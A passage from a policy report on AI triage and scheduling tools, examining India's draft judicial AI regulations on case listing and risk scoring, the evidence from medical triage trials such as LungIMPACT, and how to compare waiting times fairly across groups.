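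No final version of the regulations seems to have followed. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) was still calling them a draft on 24 November, although the Chief Justice had told a hearing on 13 August that the judiciary had "already well regulated AI use" and that the regulations were on the website (LiveLaw, 2026). Even a final version would take effect in the Supreme Court only when the Chief Justice of India sets a date, and in each state only when the High Court's chief justice does.

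In a hypothetical case, the registry verifies a prisoner's bail application on a Tuesday, so he should get a hearing by Thursday. A listing tool misclassifies the application as a property dispute and schedules it for the following Monday, so he spends four more days in jail.

Regulation 3 defines "scheduling and listing of matters" as an administrative function, along with computing fees and issuing certified copies. The prisoner's four days therefore count as an office error, not as part of judging his case.

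Regulation 19 permits the tool as a form of "docket prioritisation" if the responsible judicial body approves it in writing and named officers supervise and verify the work. Regulation 16 adds a presumption in favour of adopting AI and requires anyone who refuses a tool to record their reasons.

The verification may never take place. Regulation 8 generally requires officers to take reasonable care to check AI output before they use it, but waives the check for whole classes of tool if they do only administrative work and the AI Secretariat, the office that supports the judges' committee, certifies them as reliable. The draft gives no figure for reliability. The Supreme Court received 307 new cases on an average working day in August 2024, so a certified tool that misplaced one case in a hundred would make about three mistakes a day. Regulations 9 and 38 still require continuous monitoring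 and an audit at least once a year, but these may find the prisoner's case only after he has spent the extra days in jail.

The waiver is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. Regulation 12 requires human review where AI poses higher risks to personal liberty. A careful committee could rely on that to keep bail cases out of the waiver, but the text also allows a hurried one to include them on the grounds that listing is administrative by definition.

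Regulation 40 leaves the supervising officer full discretion to accept, modify or reject the software's recommendations. She could have moved the prisoner's application to Thursday, but she did not know about it.

Regulation 43 requires the court to inform the parties when AI materially assists with case management that may affect their proceedings. The prisoner would learn that software had helped to make the list, but not necessarily that it had misclassified his case as a boundary dispute.

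If he does find out, regulation 52 gives him no direct remedy. It lets a person harmed by a court's use of AI apply to that court only if regulation 20 prohibits that use, and listing is permitted. High Courts can choose to set up wider complaint procedures. Regulation 53 preserves any other legal remedy he already had, and in practice the quickest may be an urgency letter from his lawyer. A prisoner without an attentive lawyer would probably wait until Monday.

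SCAORA objects to this treatment of listing in its comments. It argues that AI-assisted decisions about urgent cases and filing defects can substantially affect people's rights, although the draft calls them administrative, and that overworked staff tend to defer to a machine. It wants limits on AI in any administrative task that materially influences the outcome of a case. The digital rights group SFLC.in makes a related complaint in its *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which criticises the draft for not classifying AI systems by risk.

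SCAORA's limit might be too broad. Almost any hearing date can influence a case, so a strict version might stop a program from giving ordinary new cases the next Monday or Friday, even though that schedule harms nobody. The court's circular already lists bail, the death penalty, unlawful detention, eviction and demolition as cases that cannot wait. For a narrower limit, the drafters could exclude from the regulation 8 waiver any tool that sets dates in those cases, and extend the regulation 52 remedy to people whom a permitted tool wrongly delays.

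SCAORA also questions whether the Supreme Court can impose such rules on the High Courts, which have their own rule-making powers. Letting each High Court's chief justice choose the starting date weakens that objection, but it gives prisoners in different states different protection.

### Custody time, adjournments and bail risk

Regulation 20 sets the outer limit on what software may rank. It prohibits "risk scoring", which regulation 3 defines as estimating how likely a person is to do something in future, such as commit an offence or fail to appear in court. It also prohibits using AI to predict, profile or infer the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers. No authority may relax these bans. Three hypothetical tools show where the limit falls.

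A registrar could have software rank bail applications by time already spent in custody, longest first. Because the program counts past days and doesn't predict anyone's behaviour, regulation 20 allows it as long as the court discloses it and can explain it. If the program only subtracts one date from another, it may not count as AI, since regulation 3 excludes general-purpose software that does not depend on AI. If a language model extracts the arrest date from a scanned petition, the regulations do apply, and a misread year could move a prisoner hundreds of places in the list.

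Even this simple count requires a judgement. One man has spent 700 days in jail on a charge that carries up to ten years, and another has spent 500 days on a charge that carries up to two. The first man goes ahead if cases are ranked by days served, but the second goes ahead if they are ranked by share of the maximum sentence, with 68% against 19%. There is good reason to prefer ranking by share, because in another 230 days the second man will have served the longest sentence any court could give him, and after that even a conviction cannot justify keeping him. The judges should decide which measure to use, and they won't find the answer in any regulation about AI.

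A second registrar wants to stop wasting court time on hearings that lawyers postpone. She asks for a tool that predicts adjournments from each lawyer's record and gives the best slots to cases likely to go ahead. Regulation 19 allows AI for hearing scheduling, but regulation 20 bans predicting the conduct of legal representatives, and the ban prevails because it is absolute. This seems right, because a client would otherwise wait longer for what her lawyer did in other people's cases, and the lawyers with the worst records may be the overloaded ones who act for the poor.

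The registrar might try to get round the ban by sorting cases by past facts instead of predictions. If a lawyer has asked for adjournments in twelve of his last twenty hearings, a tool could forecast a 60% chance that he will ask again, or it could sort cases by the share of past hearings in which each lawyer asked for one. Both methods produce the same order. A committee asked to approve the sorted list could ask whether the fact used for sorting would still matter if it predicted nothing. Time in custody would still matter because the prisoner has already lost those days, but a lawyer's adjournments in unrelated cases would matter only as a reason to punish him through his clients.

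The court can recover most of the wasted time without ranking anybody. If a bench has time for 20 hearings and lawyers postpone a quarter of listed cases, it can list 27 and expect about 20 to go ahead. Choudhury explains that since December 2025 a lawyer who wants an adjournment has had to get the other side's consent, give a reason and disclose how many adjournments the case has already had. A judge who sees that number can refuse the request, and so address the lawyer's conduct in the case where it occurred.

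The last tool scores how likely an accused person is to abscond or reoffend on bail. Regulation 20 bans it "for any purpose", so a court could not use the score even to hear low-risk prisoners sooner. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) connects the ban with the long argument over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. India gives up any benefit such scores might have, but avoids having to argue about each one.

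The wording of this ban could cover more than intended. Its examples of risk scoring include "evaluation of bail eligibility". A program that flags prisoners who have been in custody past a legal time limit evaluates eligibility in the ordinary sense, although it predicts nothing. Read with the definition in regulation 3, the ban should not cover such a program, but a cautious official might still refuse to approve it. That would hurt prisoners who are already legally entitled to ask for release. A clarifying sentence in the final text would remove the doubt.

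### Giving early-hearing applications to AI

On 21 November 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi told a conference in Jabalpur that AI should handle applications for an early hearing in the Supreme Court and the High Courts. *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (Roy, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This should be completely taken away from the human agency". The software would consider how long a case had been pending, the best timeline for disposing of it, age and other relevant factors, including whether the case involved women. He argued that judges should spend their time on real disputes because the backlog was so large.

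Bagchi sits on the committee that issued the draft regulations, but his proposal conflicts with them. Regulation 16 bars AI from replacing humans in decision-making. If an order granting an early hearing counts as a judicial outcome, regulation 20 also bars courts from reaching it by algorithm alone. Bagchi may not consider it a judicial outcome. Jagran reported that he said in the same speech that AI should come into the courtroom but not sit in the judge's chair, which suggests he regards these applications as routine work.

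Many early-hearing applications probably need no deliberation, for example when a case has passed a published time limit or the applicant is 84 and has proof of age. But these applications come first in the order for miscellaneous days, and granting one makes other people wait longer. The factors Roy reports also leave out the main issue in such an application, which is what the applicant will lose by waiting. A two-year-old case in which the landlord has just cut off the water is more urgent than a twelve-year-old case about a pension adjustment.

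In a version that complied with the draft, software would recommend an answer and an officer would decide. The waiver in regulation 8 might free that officer from checking the recommendations, which would bring the result close to what Bagchi asked for. A safer division would let software grant requests that meet a published rule and send the rest to a person, so that software never refuses a request. The US disability fast track has a similar safeguard, since its score can speed up an approval but cannot cause a denial. The safeguard is weaker in a court because each automatic grant still pushes somebody else back, so the rule would have to stay narrow.

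### Favouritism against judgement

The best reason to automate listing is that the present system gives a few people a great deal of discretion. The Supreme Court confirmed the Chief Justice's position as master of the roster in *Shanti Bhushan v Union of India* in 2018. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate-on-record, told Supreme Court Observer that this "unilateral and unchecked power" is hard to reconcile with the Constitution's checks and balances, and that AI could make allocation more transparent. Software would at least scrutinise every petition in the same way. It has no ties to large firms, and it would avoid the delays Gupta described, in which cases stalled because the one official handling them was away.

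Malak Bhatt, another advocate-on-record, sees the danger as "the erosion of accountable discretion". He accepts that software can sort cases by objective markers such as subject or a legal deadline, but thinks that priority often depends on context and legal judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether an eviction case can wait a week, and the delay may leave the tenant's right worthless by the time judges hear the case. Bhatt expects mistakes to fall more heavily on vulnerable people, because they often file with thin paperwork and software that works from documents may rank their cases low.

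Software must also rely on what lawyers write. Dwivedi, who sees no great danger in AI listing, concedes that pleadings are often one-sided and suggests that courts order lawyers to pay costs if they distort them to influence the software. Mahfooz Nazki, a third advocate-on-record, expects lawyers to learn which keywords move a case up and to draft accordingly. The court's "urgent interim relief" category is especially vulnerable, since a lawyer can ask for a temporary order in almost any case. If half the petitions used the right phrase, the urgent category would be too large to help anybody in it, and the tenant with a real emergency would wait behind cases drafted to look urgent.

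The complaint about favouritism is serious, but it is at least as good an argument for a fixed public rule as for AI. The circular of November 2025 gave urgent new cases an automatic date using only a list of categories and a two-day limit. The choice of bench can change a case's result as well as its date, and a random draw among the judges qualified to hear the case would be harder to manipulate than a model whose weights some official has to set. The draft regulations allow AI for "judicial resource allocation" without making clear whether that includes choosing the bench. They should exclude bench selection unless the Chief Justice publishes the rule that the software follows.

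Fixed rules don't cover exceptional cases, and Bhatt's objection is strong for these. He wants litigants to be able to ask a designated authority for an urgent date and to receive recorded reasons for the answer. The court already has the form, the letter and the mentioning officer. It would have to add a line or two of written reasons for each refusal. A registrar could then compare these across law firms to see whether prominent firms still do better.

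## Testing a triage tool before it ranks real patients

A triage tool's worst mistakes are hard to see once it is in use, because a wrongly ranked case looks like any other case still waiting. The people responsible for a queue therefore need to learn how a tool behaves before it changes anybody's place. Hospitals have the most experience of this, and a sensible sequence of tests has four stages:

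| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The tool scores old records | How many urgent cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises | Whether anyone would wait less |
| Queue simulation | A computer model combines those error rates with real arrival and working times | How waits would change for everybody, including missed urgent cases | Whether staff would follow the new order and the next department could keep up |
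| Silent running | The tool scores live cases, but staff don't see the scores | Whether it copes with today's records and patients | How staff would respond to it |
| Controlled trial | Staff use the tool on days or at sites chosen at random | Whether patients get a diagnosis or treatment sooner | Rare harms, and results in very different hospitals |

### Good marks on past cases

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested a language model on past emergency cases, drawing on the records of 251,000 visits by adults. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, explains that they compared its judgements with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that nurses use when patients arrive. The model, GPT-4, picked the more severe of two patients 89% of the time across 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that physicians also judged, it scored 88% and they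 scored 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?*

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well do better, but the test would still leave out most of what a hospital needs to know. A department has to rank everyone in its waiting room, and a score of nine correct pairs in ten doesn't show whether the errors are harmless swaps between similar patients or heart attacks ranked below sprains.

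The nurses' own ratings are also an imperfect standard. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, cite studies in which staff put between 15% and 33% of patients in the wrong category. A tool tested against those ratings would score higher if it repeated the staff's mistakes than if it corrected them. Researchers can instead compare the tool's scores with what happened to patients next, such as emergency surgery or death. But if a nurse rushed a patient in and prompt treatment saved him, he may look in the records like someone who never needed urgent care.

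### Three tools with the same accuracy

The example of the single officer who is busy 90% of the time shows why an accuracy figure can mislead. A fifth of her cases are urgent, and a tool that identified all of them without false alarms would cut the harm per case from 25.2 units to 11.0. Suppose the real tool has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 10% of routine cases. Out of 100 cases, it flags 16 of the 20 urgent ones and 8 of the 80 routine ones, so it classifies 88 correctly and its accuracy is 88%.

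Flagged cases make up 24% of arrivals, or a load of 0.216. The waiting-time formulas for a queue with two classes then give:

- Flagged cases: 0.9 / (1 − 0.216) = 1.1 days
- Unflagged cases: 0.9 / ((1 − 0.216) × 0.1) = 11.5 days

A missed urgent case therefore waits 11.5 days, longer than the 9 days it would wait without triage. Urgent cases still wait only 3.2 days on average, because the tool moves four in five of them ahead. The average harm per case is 14.8 units. The tool does a lot of good overall, but it lengthens the wait for the one in five urgent applicants it misses.

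Other tools with the same accuracy would have quite different effects:

| Sensitivity | Routine cases flagged | Accuracy | Average urgent wait (days) | Missed urgent wait (days) | Harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (flags nothing) | 0% | 80% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 0% | 88% | 6.2 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 88% | 3.2 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| 100% | 15% | 88% | 1.3 | – | 11.3 |

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed urgent case and a false alarm. In this queue, a missed urgent case adds about 90 units of harm and a false alarm adds two or three, so the officer should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, provided she still acts promptly on flags. A hospital comparing products should ask for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, then work out the waits those rates would produce in its own queue.

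### Simulating the whole queue

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, have published a method for testing a triage tool before it ranks real patients. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models radiologists reading scans. The inputs include how common the disease is, the tool's error rates, how fast scans arrive, how long they take to read and how many radiologists are working. The model calculates the average wait for flagged and unflagged scans, which is then used to work out the time saved for patients who have the disease, including those the tool misses.

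In the model, radiologists stop reading a routine scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and return to it later. If the single officer worked that way, flagged cases would wait 0.3 days instead of 1.1, and unflagged cases would wait 11.8 days instead of 11.5. Some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they have started, so a hospital should find out what its own staff do before relying on a forecast.

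Thompson and colleagues found that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. In the officer's queue, the tool with 80% sensitivity shortens the average wait for urgent cases by 5.8 days at a load of 0.9, but by only 0.3 days at a load of 0.5. A vendor's figure from an overstretched hospital may therefore overstate the time saved at a quieter one.

Averages can also hide the patients whom a tool harms. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. The most urgent of the eight findings they ranked was a collapsed lung:

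| Order of reading | Average time to report (minutes) | Longest time to report (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI that misses 18%, with 5% false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI that misses 5%, with 20% false alarms | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| The first AI setting plus a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| A tool that makes no mistakes | 30.3 | 320 |

The AI more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest wait by almost five hours. Making the tool miss fewer collapsed lungs did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the few it still missed had more false alarms ahead of them. Setting a maximum wait removed about two-thirds of the increase in the longest wait and added three minutes to the average. The average wait for X-rays with nothing wrong also rose, from 80 minutes to 114.

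That trade-off is worthwhile if the simulation is accurate, and every hospital that buys a ranking tool should consider a similar limit. But the simulation assumed that the radiologist always read the list in the order given, and it ended at the report, so it did not cover whether or when anyone acted on it.

### Running silently beside staff

A tool that did well on old records may do worse on current ones. A hospital may have changed its forms, or nurses may write shorter notes when the department is full. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of emergency brain scans, reports that the software performed worse during night shifts. A hospital that tested only on daytime scans would miss the decline.

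During silent running, the hospital can record how many cases the tool would have flagged each hour and which urgent cases it would have moved down the queue. It should decide beforehand what to do if the tool flags a dangerous case that staff have ranked low. For example, a clinician outside the department could check such flags within minutes and step in if necessary. The tool would then affect some patients' care during the test, but the hospital could not justify leaving a patient at risk to protect its data.

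New York's Mount Sinai health system compared a model with its nurses on nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the model accurately predicted which patients would need admission, and that adding the judgements of more than 500 nurses did not significantly improve its predictions. This is good evidence for using the model to plan beds, but weaker evidence for using it to order a waiting room, because someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may still go home the same day.

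### A fair comparison in a shared queue

Drug trials usually randomise individual patients. Doing the same to test a triage tool gives misleading results when the patients share a queue, because the patients it moves up delay those in the comparison group.

Suppose the single officer applies the tool with 80% sensitivity to a random half of her cases. Urgent cases in that half wait 2.8 days on average, and urgent cases in the other half wait 10.1, so the tool seems to save 7.3 days. If she used it for everyone, urgent waits would fall from 9 days to 3.2, a saving of 5.8. The trial would overstate the benefit by about a quarter, because cases the tool moves up delay those in the other half. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but needs many hospitals. Randomising days is a compromise that works best if staff clear the queue overnight.

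Comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones is worse still. In the officer's queue the gap between them is 10.3 days, but triage shortens the wait for flagged cases by only 7.9 days. The other 2.4 days are the delay that triage adds for unflagged cases.

### Chest X-rays at five NHS trusts

The strongest test of a ranking tool in the English health service is the LungIMPACT trial, published in March 2026 as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues). The trial analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. Commercial software called qXR read every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted the radiology department to the abnormal ones so that staff could report them first.

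The table gives the median time from X-ray to each later step:

| Step | Days without AI ranking | Days with AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Computed tomography (CT) scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the faster report was statistically significant. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ significantly either.

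The reason is that most of the delay came after the report. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so even if the whole gain had carried through to diagnosis, the median patient would have been diagnosed half a day sooner. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", Woznitza said in a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH (2026)), citing the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Across the trial only 477 scans met that limit, about as many on days with ranking as on days without.

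In an earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that time can be saved between the X-ray and the CT scan.

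LungIMPACT concludes that hospitals should not use AI to rank X-rays in this setting. The advice is sound, since the ranking feature costs money and produced no visible benefit for patients. However, the trial does not rule out a benefit. It was designed to detect a ten-day improvement in time to diagnosis, and its results, based on 558 cancers, are compatible with diagnosis being anywhere from 17% faster to 16% slower.

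Even the thirteen hours may be an overestimate. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, researchers assigned AI ranking to five weekdays in each fortnight. Reports typically took a day or two, so an X-ray from a day without ranking could still be waiting the next morning when newly flagged X-rays went ahead of it. Some of the thirteen-hour difference would then come from delays to the comparison group.

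An earlier simulation, described in *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, had predicted a much larger benefit, with the reporting delay for critical X-rays falling from 11.2 days to 2.7. The hospitals in that simulation had a much longer queue than the LungIMPACT trusts, which typically reported within two days, so a tool had more delay to remove.

Radiologists could see the software's findings on every day of the LungIMPACT trial, so it did not test whether AI helps people read X-rays. The University of Oxford mentions a £20 million government plan to put AI chest X-ray analysis in every English trust by 2029, which could therefore still be worthwhile. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiology report had not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had marked the X-ray as abnormal. Catching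 some of those cancers earlier might help patients more than any change in reading order. But it would take a lot of checking, because experts who reviewed 26,505 disagreements between the software and the reports found nothing to act on in about four-fifths of them.

The trial is also a good model of independence. A statistician analysed the results without input from the investigators or the developer, and the researchers published a disappointing finding about a product already on sale.

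### Head scans and stroke alerts

Bleeding in the brain is a more promising target because minutes can matter. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reports on a model that ran live for three months at Geisinger, an American health system, and moved routine head scans into the urgent queue if it detected a bleed. The study compared the time to diagnosis for those scans with that for scans that stayed routine. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, reports a real-world deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. A flawed comparison probably can't explain all of such a large drop, but a buyer should ask whether 512 minutes was the median before the software was installed or the median for patients it left in the routine queue.

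In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) studied 8,723 head scans at the University of Chicago, of which software flagged 1,829. Among emergency patients, radiologists did not open flagged scans significantly sooner than unflagged ones, probably because they were already opening emergency scans quickly and the software had little queue to reorder.

The same review describes software that detects a blocked artery in the brain. Its use was associated with the stroke team being alerted 22 minutes sooner and clot removal starting 23 minutes sooner after the patient reached the hospital. All the time saved on the alert seems to have carried through to treatment, perhaps because a stroke team stands ready to act, whereas patients with suspected lung cancer had to wait for an appointment.

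### Software for emergency triage nurses

Studies of AI in emergency triage are mostly weaker than LungIMPACT. A systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found six studies from 2020 to 2025, each with between 146 and 22,272 patients. They were a mix of observational studies and trials of systems still in development.

The word "randomisation" can also make a study seem stronger than it is. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* is an observational study that compares an AI-assisted system with two standard scales, using 6,000 patients for each, and reports shorter waits and fewer medical errors with AI. It used stratified randomisation to balance the groups by age and sex, but they may still have differed in how ill the patients were. The paper says it can't firmly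 establish cause.

The most extensive figures are for TriageGO, which three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The software uses age, vital signs, symptoms and medical history to predict whether a patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. It then suggests one of five urgency levels, which the nurse can reject. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) compares 180 days before and after the software's introduction at each site, covering 170,723 visits in all. Nurses put 35% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24%, which sent more people to quick treatment areas. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, a drop of about 16 minutes after adjusting for other changes.

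The paper is mainly about money. Revenue rose by $15.4 million as visits increased by 9.6%, and the paper attributes the extra visits to greater efficiency. Its own model makes that doubtful, because if staff provide the same total hours of care, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients. Nearly half of the growth therefore needs another explanation, which may be that emergency visits were recovering after the pandemic. Some of the paper's authors work for Danaher, the vendor's corporate group. The most a hospital could pay for such a tool without losing money is $66.02 a visit under the paper's preferred way of counting costs and $4.69 under the usual public-policy method.

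A shorter average stay doesn't show that the sickest patients saw a doctor sooner. The analysis also leaves out the 2% of visits in which the patient left before staff had decided what to do, and some of those patients may have left because the wait was too long.

Mayo Clinic Arizona got a similar gain without clinicians using any software. Researchers combined predictions about patients with a mathematical model of how they move through the emergency department, then reduced the result to a simple decision tree. In a 13-week field trial with 11,015 patients, stays were 11 minutes (4.2%) shorter, and patients were no more likely to return within 72 hours (Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding*). A hospital considering a product like TriageGO should test it against a similar decision tree, because a printed one costs almost nothing to run.

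### Surgical waiting lists and referral letters

English hospitals rank planned operations with priority codes that surgeons' associations drew up in 2020. Patients coded P2 should have surgery within a month and those coded P3 within three months, while P4 patients can wait longer. Some hospitals, including several in Cheshire and Merseyside, have added software from the company C2-Ai that estimates each waiting patient's risk of death or complications.

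A score that accurately predicts complications from surgery can still put patients in the wrong order. An 85-year-old with heart failure who needs a hernia repaired may face a high risk of complications whether he has the operation now or in six months. A healthy 50-year-old with gallstones faces a low risk, but each month of waiting adds to the chance of an emergency admission. When a hospital tests the score on past cases, it should check whether the score identifies the patients who got worse while they waited, as well as those who did badly in surgery.

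Points formulas need testing too. *Literature review on the prioritisation of referrals in interdisciplinary teams* (2024), from Ireland's National Disability Authority, describes an occupational therapy score that gives two points each for living alone, having an exhausted caregiver and having a condition that has worsened rapidly. The review found that staff still disagree about urgency when they follow structured criteria. A hospital can measure this disagreement by having two clinicians independently score the same fifty patients. If their rankings differ widely, software trained on either clinician's scores will learn an arbitrary standard.

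Software that grades referral letters has mostly reached only the first stage of testing. In Roberts's test of language models, the best ones agreed with specialists on 18 of 20 invented rheumatology letters. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 urgent letters. If a fifth of its letters are urgent, specialists would need to grade about 1,250 in total, which would take a small team a few weeks. Real letters would also include the faded scans and missing blood results that invented ones leave out.

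The next step would be to run the model silently on every incoming letter for a few months. The hospital should count how many urgent patients the model would have put in a slower category and how much longer they would have waited. If the model puts a letter in "within a month" when it belongs in "within a week", the patient waits about three weeks longer, but the error lowers the accuracy figure by the same amount as one that changes the wait by a day.

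### The NHS App tool

England's largest planned rollout of AI triage is based on the results of a trial at one GP practice, Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, which serves 23,000 patients across four sites. Patients answer questions in the NHS App and sometimes send photographs. The tool writes a summary for a clinician to review, and the practice then phones or texts the patient with the next step, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*. More than 200,000 patients in London are due to get the tool by mid-2027, and every user of the app by April 2028.

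NHS England says the trial cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% and maintained patient satisfaction. An ordinary online form might have shortened the phone queue as much, since patients who fill one in don't need to call. A trial would have to compare the tool with such a form to show that the AI made the difference. The announcement gives no figures for missed urgent cases, waits for an appointment or the time clinicians spent reading summaries. If a clinician reviewed every request in Sussex, the trial did not test what would happen if the app sent a patient to a pharmacy without review.

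NHS England is promoting its own programme, so independent evaluation matters. The University of Oxford is involved in two studies that will measure different things.

The first, with the research institute RAND Europe, is due to finish in January 2027. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out its protocol. The researchers will interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and other experts, watch six to eight GP staff use AI triage, and hold workshops with patients, clinicians, suppliers and officials. These methods can reveal who struggles with the app and what extra work it creates for receptionists, but they can't measure whether urgent patients wait less, and the researchers don't claim they will.

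Shaw and colleagues will also propose how to monitor such tools, including what should trigger a review, a suspension or a return to the old system. Officials were due to receive a draft by the end of November 2026 and the final version by the end of December. This is useful work, but it arrives after ministers have chosen a date for the national rollout.

The University of Oxford says the second study will examine how long patients wait for same-day care, as well as continuity of care and value for money. An Oxford team is working with Visiba, a company that sells triage software, at the same Sussex practice, with £709,630 of public research money. Their system adds information from patients' medical records to the symptoms they report. The study runs until August 2027, about eight months before the national deadline. Because it covers only one practice and has a vendor as a partner, it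 will be more convincing if the team publishes in advance what it will compare and keeps the company out of the analysis.

Neither study seems to have reported results yet. Shaw and colleagues describe the evidence on AI triage at the first point of contact as limited and often based on hoped-for benefits.

The London rollout could provide the missing trial at little extra cost. It covers 200,000 patients, equivalent to about nine practices the size of Wealden Ridge, and the practices can't all start on the same day. NHS England could draw lots for the starting order and compare practices that have the tool with those still waiting for it. It should measure how long urgent patients wait to see a clinician, how many of the people the tool sends elsewhere go to A&E within a week, and how long patients wait if they phone instead of using the app.

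## Comparing waits across groups and correcting them

An office can cut its average wait while some groups of applicants wait longer than before. It can detect this only by comparing waits across groups, and people who argue about such comparisons often mean different things by a "fair" wait.

### Four measures of a fair wait

- **Equal average wait:** everyone in one group waits as long, on average, as everyone in the other.
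- **Equal wait at equal urgency:** urgent cases wait equally long in both groups, and so do routine cases.
- **Equal sensitivity:** the system recognises the same share of each group's urgent cases.
- **Equal harm from waiting:** each person's delay harm multiplied by their wait, averaged over the group, gives the same figure in both.

These measures can conflict when one group has more urgent cases than the other. Suppose half of the single officer's applicants are over 50, and 30% of their cases are urgent, compared with 10% for the younger half. A fifth of all cases are then urgent, as before. The tool flags 80% of urgent cases and 10% of routine ones in both age groups.

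| Ordering rule | Average wait, older (days) | Average wait, younger (days) | Harm per case, older | Harm per case, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 9.0 | 9.0 | 33.3 | 17.1 |
| Flagged cases first | 8.3 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 12.6 |

First come, first served gives everyone the same wait, but older applicants suffer almost twice as much harm as younger ones because more of their cases are urgent. With the tool, older applicants wait less than younger ones but still suffer more harm. Younger applicants could therefore correctly complain that they wait longer, and older applicants that they suffer more.

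The tool treats older and younger applicants alike, and urgent applicants in both groups wait 3.2 days. The officer would have to delay some older applicants' urgent cases to equalise the average waits, whereas equalising the harm would mean putting older applicants ahead of younger ones with identical cases.

In a queue ranked by urgency, the best default standard is that equally urgent cases wait equally long across groups, because it compares people whom delay would hurt equally. The comparison needs a measure of urgency that does not come from the triage tool. Otherwise, urgent cases that the tool misses count as routine, and the comparison cannot reveal them.

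### How a scoring gap becomes a waiting gap

Now suppose half of the applicants write in their first language and half in their second, and a fifth of the cases in each group are urgent. The tool flags 10% of routine cases as urgent in both groups, but it flags 90% of urgent cases in the first-language group and 60% in the second-language group.

Out of 100 cases, the tool flags 15 urgent ones and 8 routine ones. Flagged cases wait 1.13 days and unflagged cases 11.35 days, so urgent cases wait:

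- First-language applicants: 0.9 × 1.13 + 0.1 × 11.35 = 2.2 days
- Second-language applicants: 0.6 × 1.13 + 0.4 × 11.35 = 5.2 days

Urgent cases in the second group wait 2.4 times as long on average as those in the first. A missed case waits ten times as long as a flagged one, so the average depends mostly on the share of urgent cases the tool misses, which is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second.

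A manager could easily overlook this because the two groups differ little in the tool's accuracy (90% and 84%) or in average wait across all cases (8.7 and 9.3 days). In this queue, each extra ten percentage points of sensitivity shorten an urgent applicant's wait by about a day. If the load were 0.5, the whole thirty-point gap would change that wait by less than a fifth of a day. Shortage magnifies the unequal treatment, much as it does in Moon and Guha's housing model.

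### Gaps in real emergency departments

Staff also recognise urgency better in some groups than in others. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 departments in northern California. Nurses gave an urgent rating to only 66% of the patients who went on to need life-stabilising treatment, and they were more likely to underrate Black patients than White ones. A hospital considering a triage tool should therefore compare the tool's gap between groups with its nurses' gap, which may be larger or smaller.

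Researchers who compare waits have to decide what to hold constant. In *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026) used 413,893 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to compare patients by race, age, sex, language and insurance within each level of the nurses' severity scale. With so many visits, even a trivial difference will usually be statistically significant, so they judged differences mainly by size. Readers of similar studies should too, since a statistically significant gap may amount to a minute.

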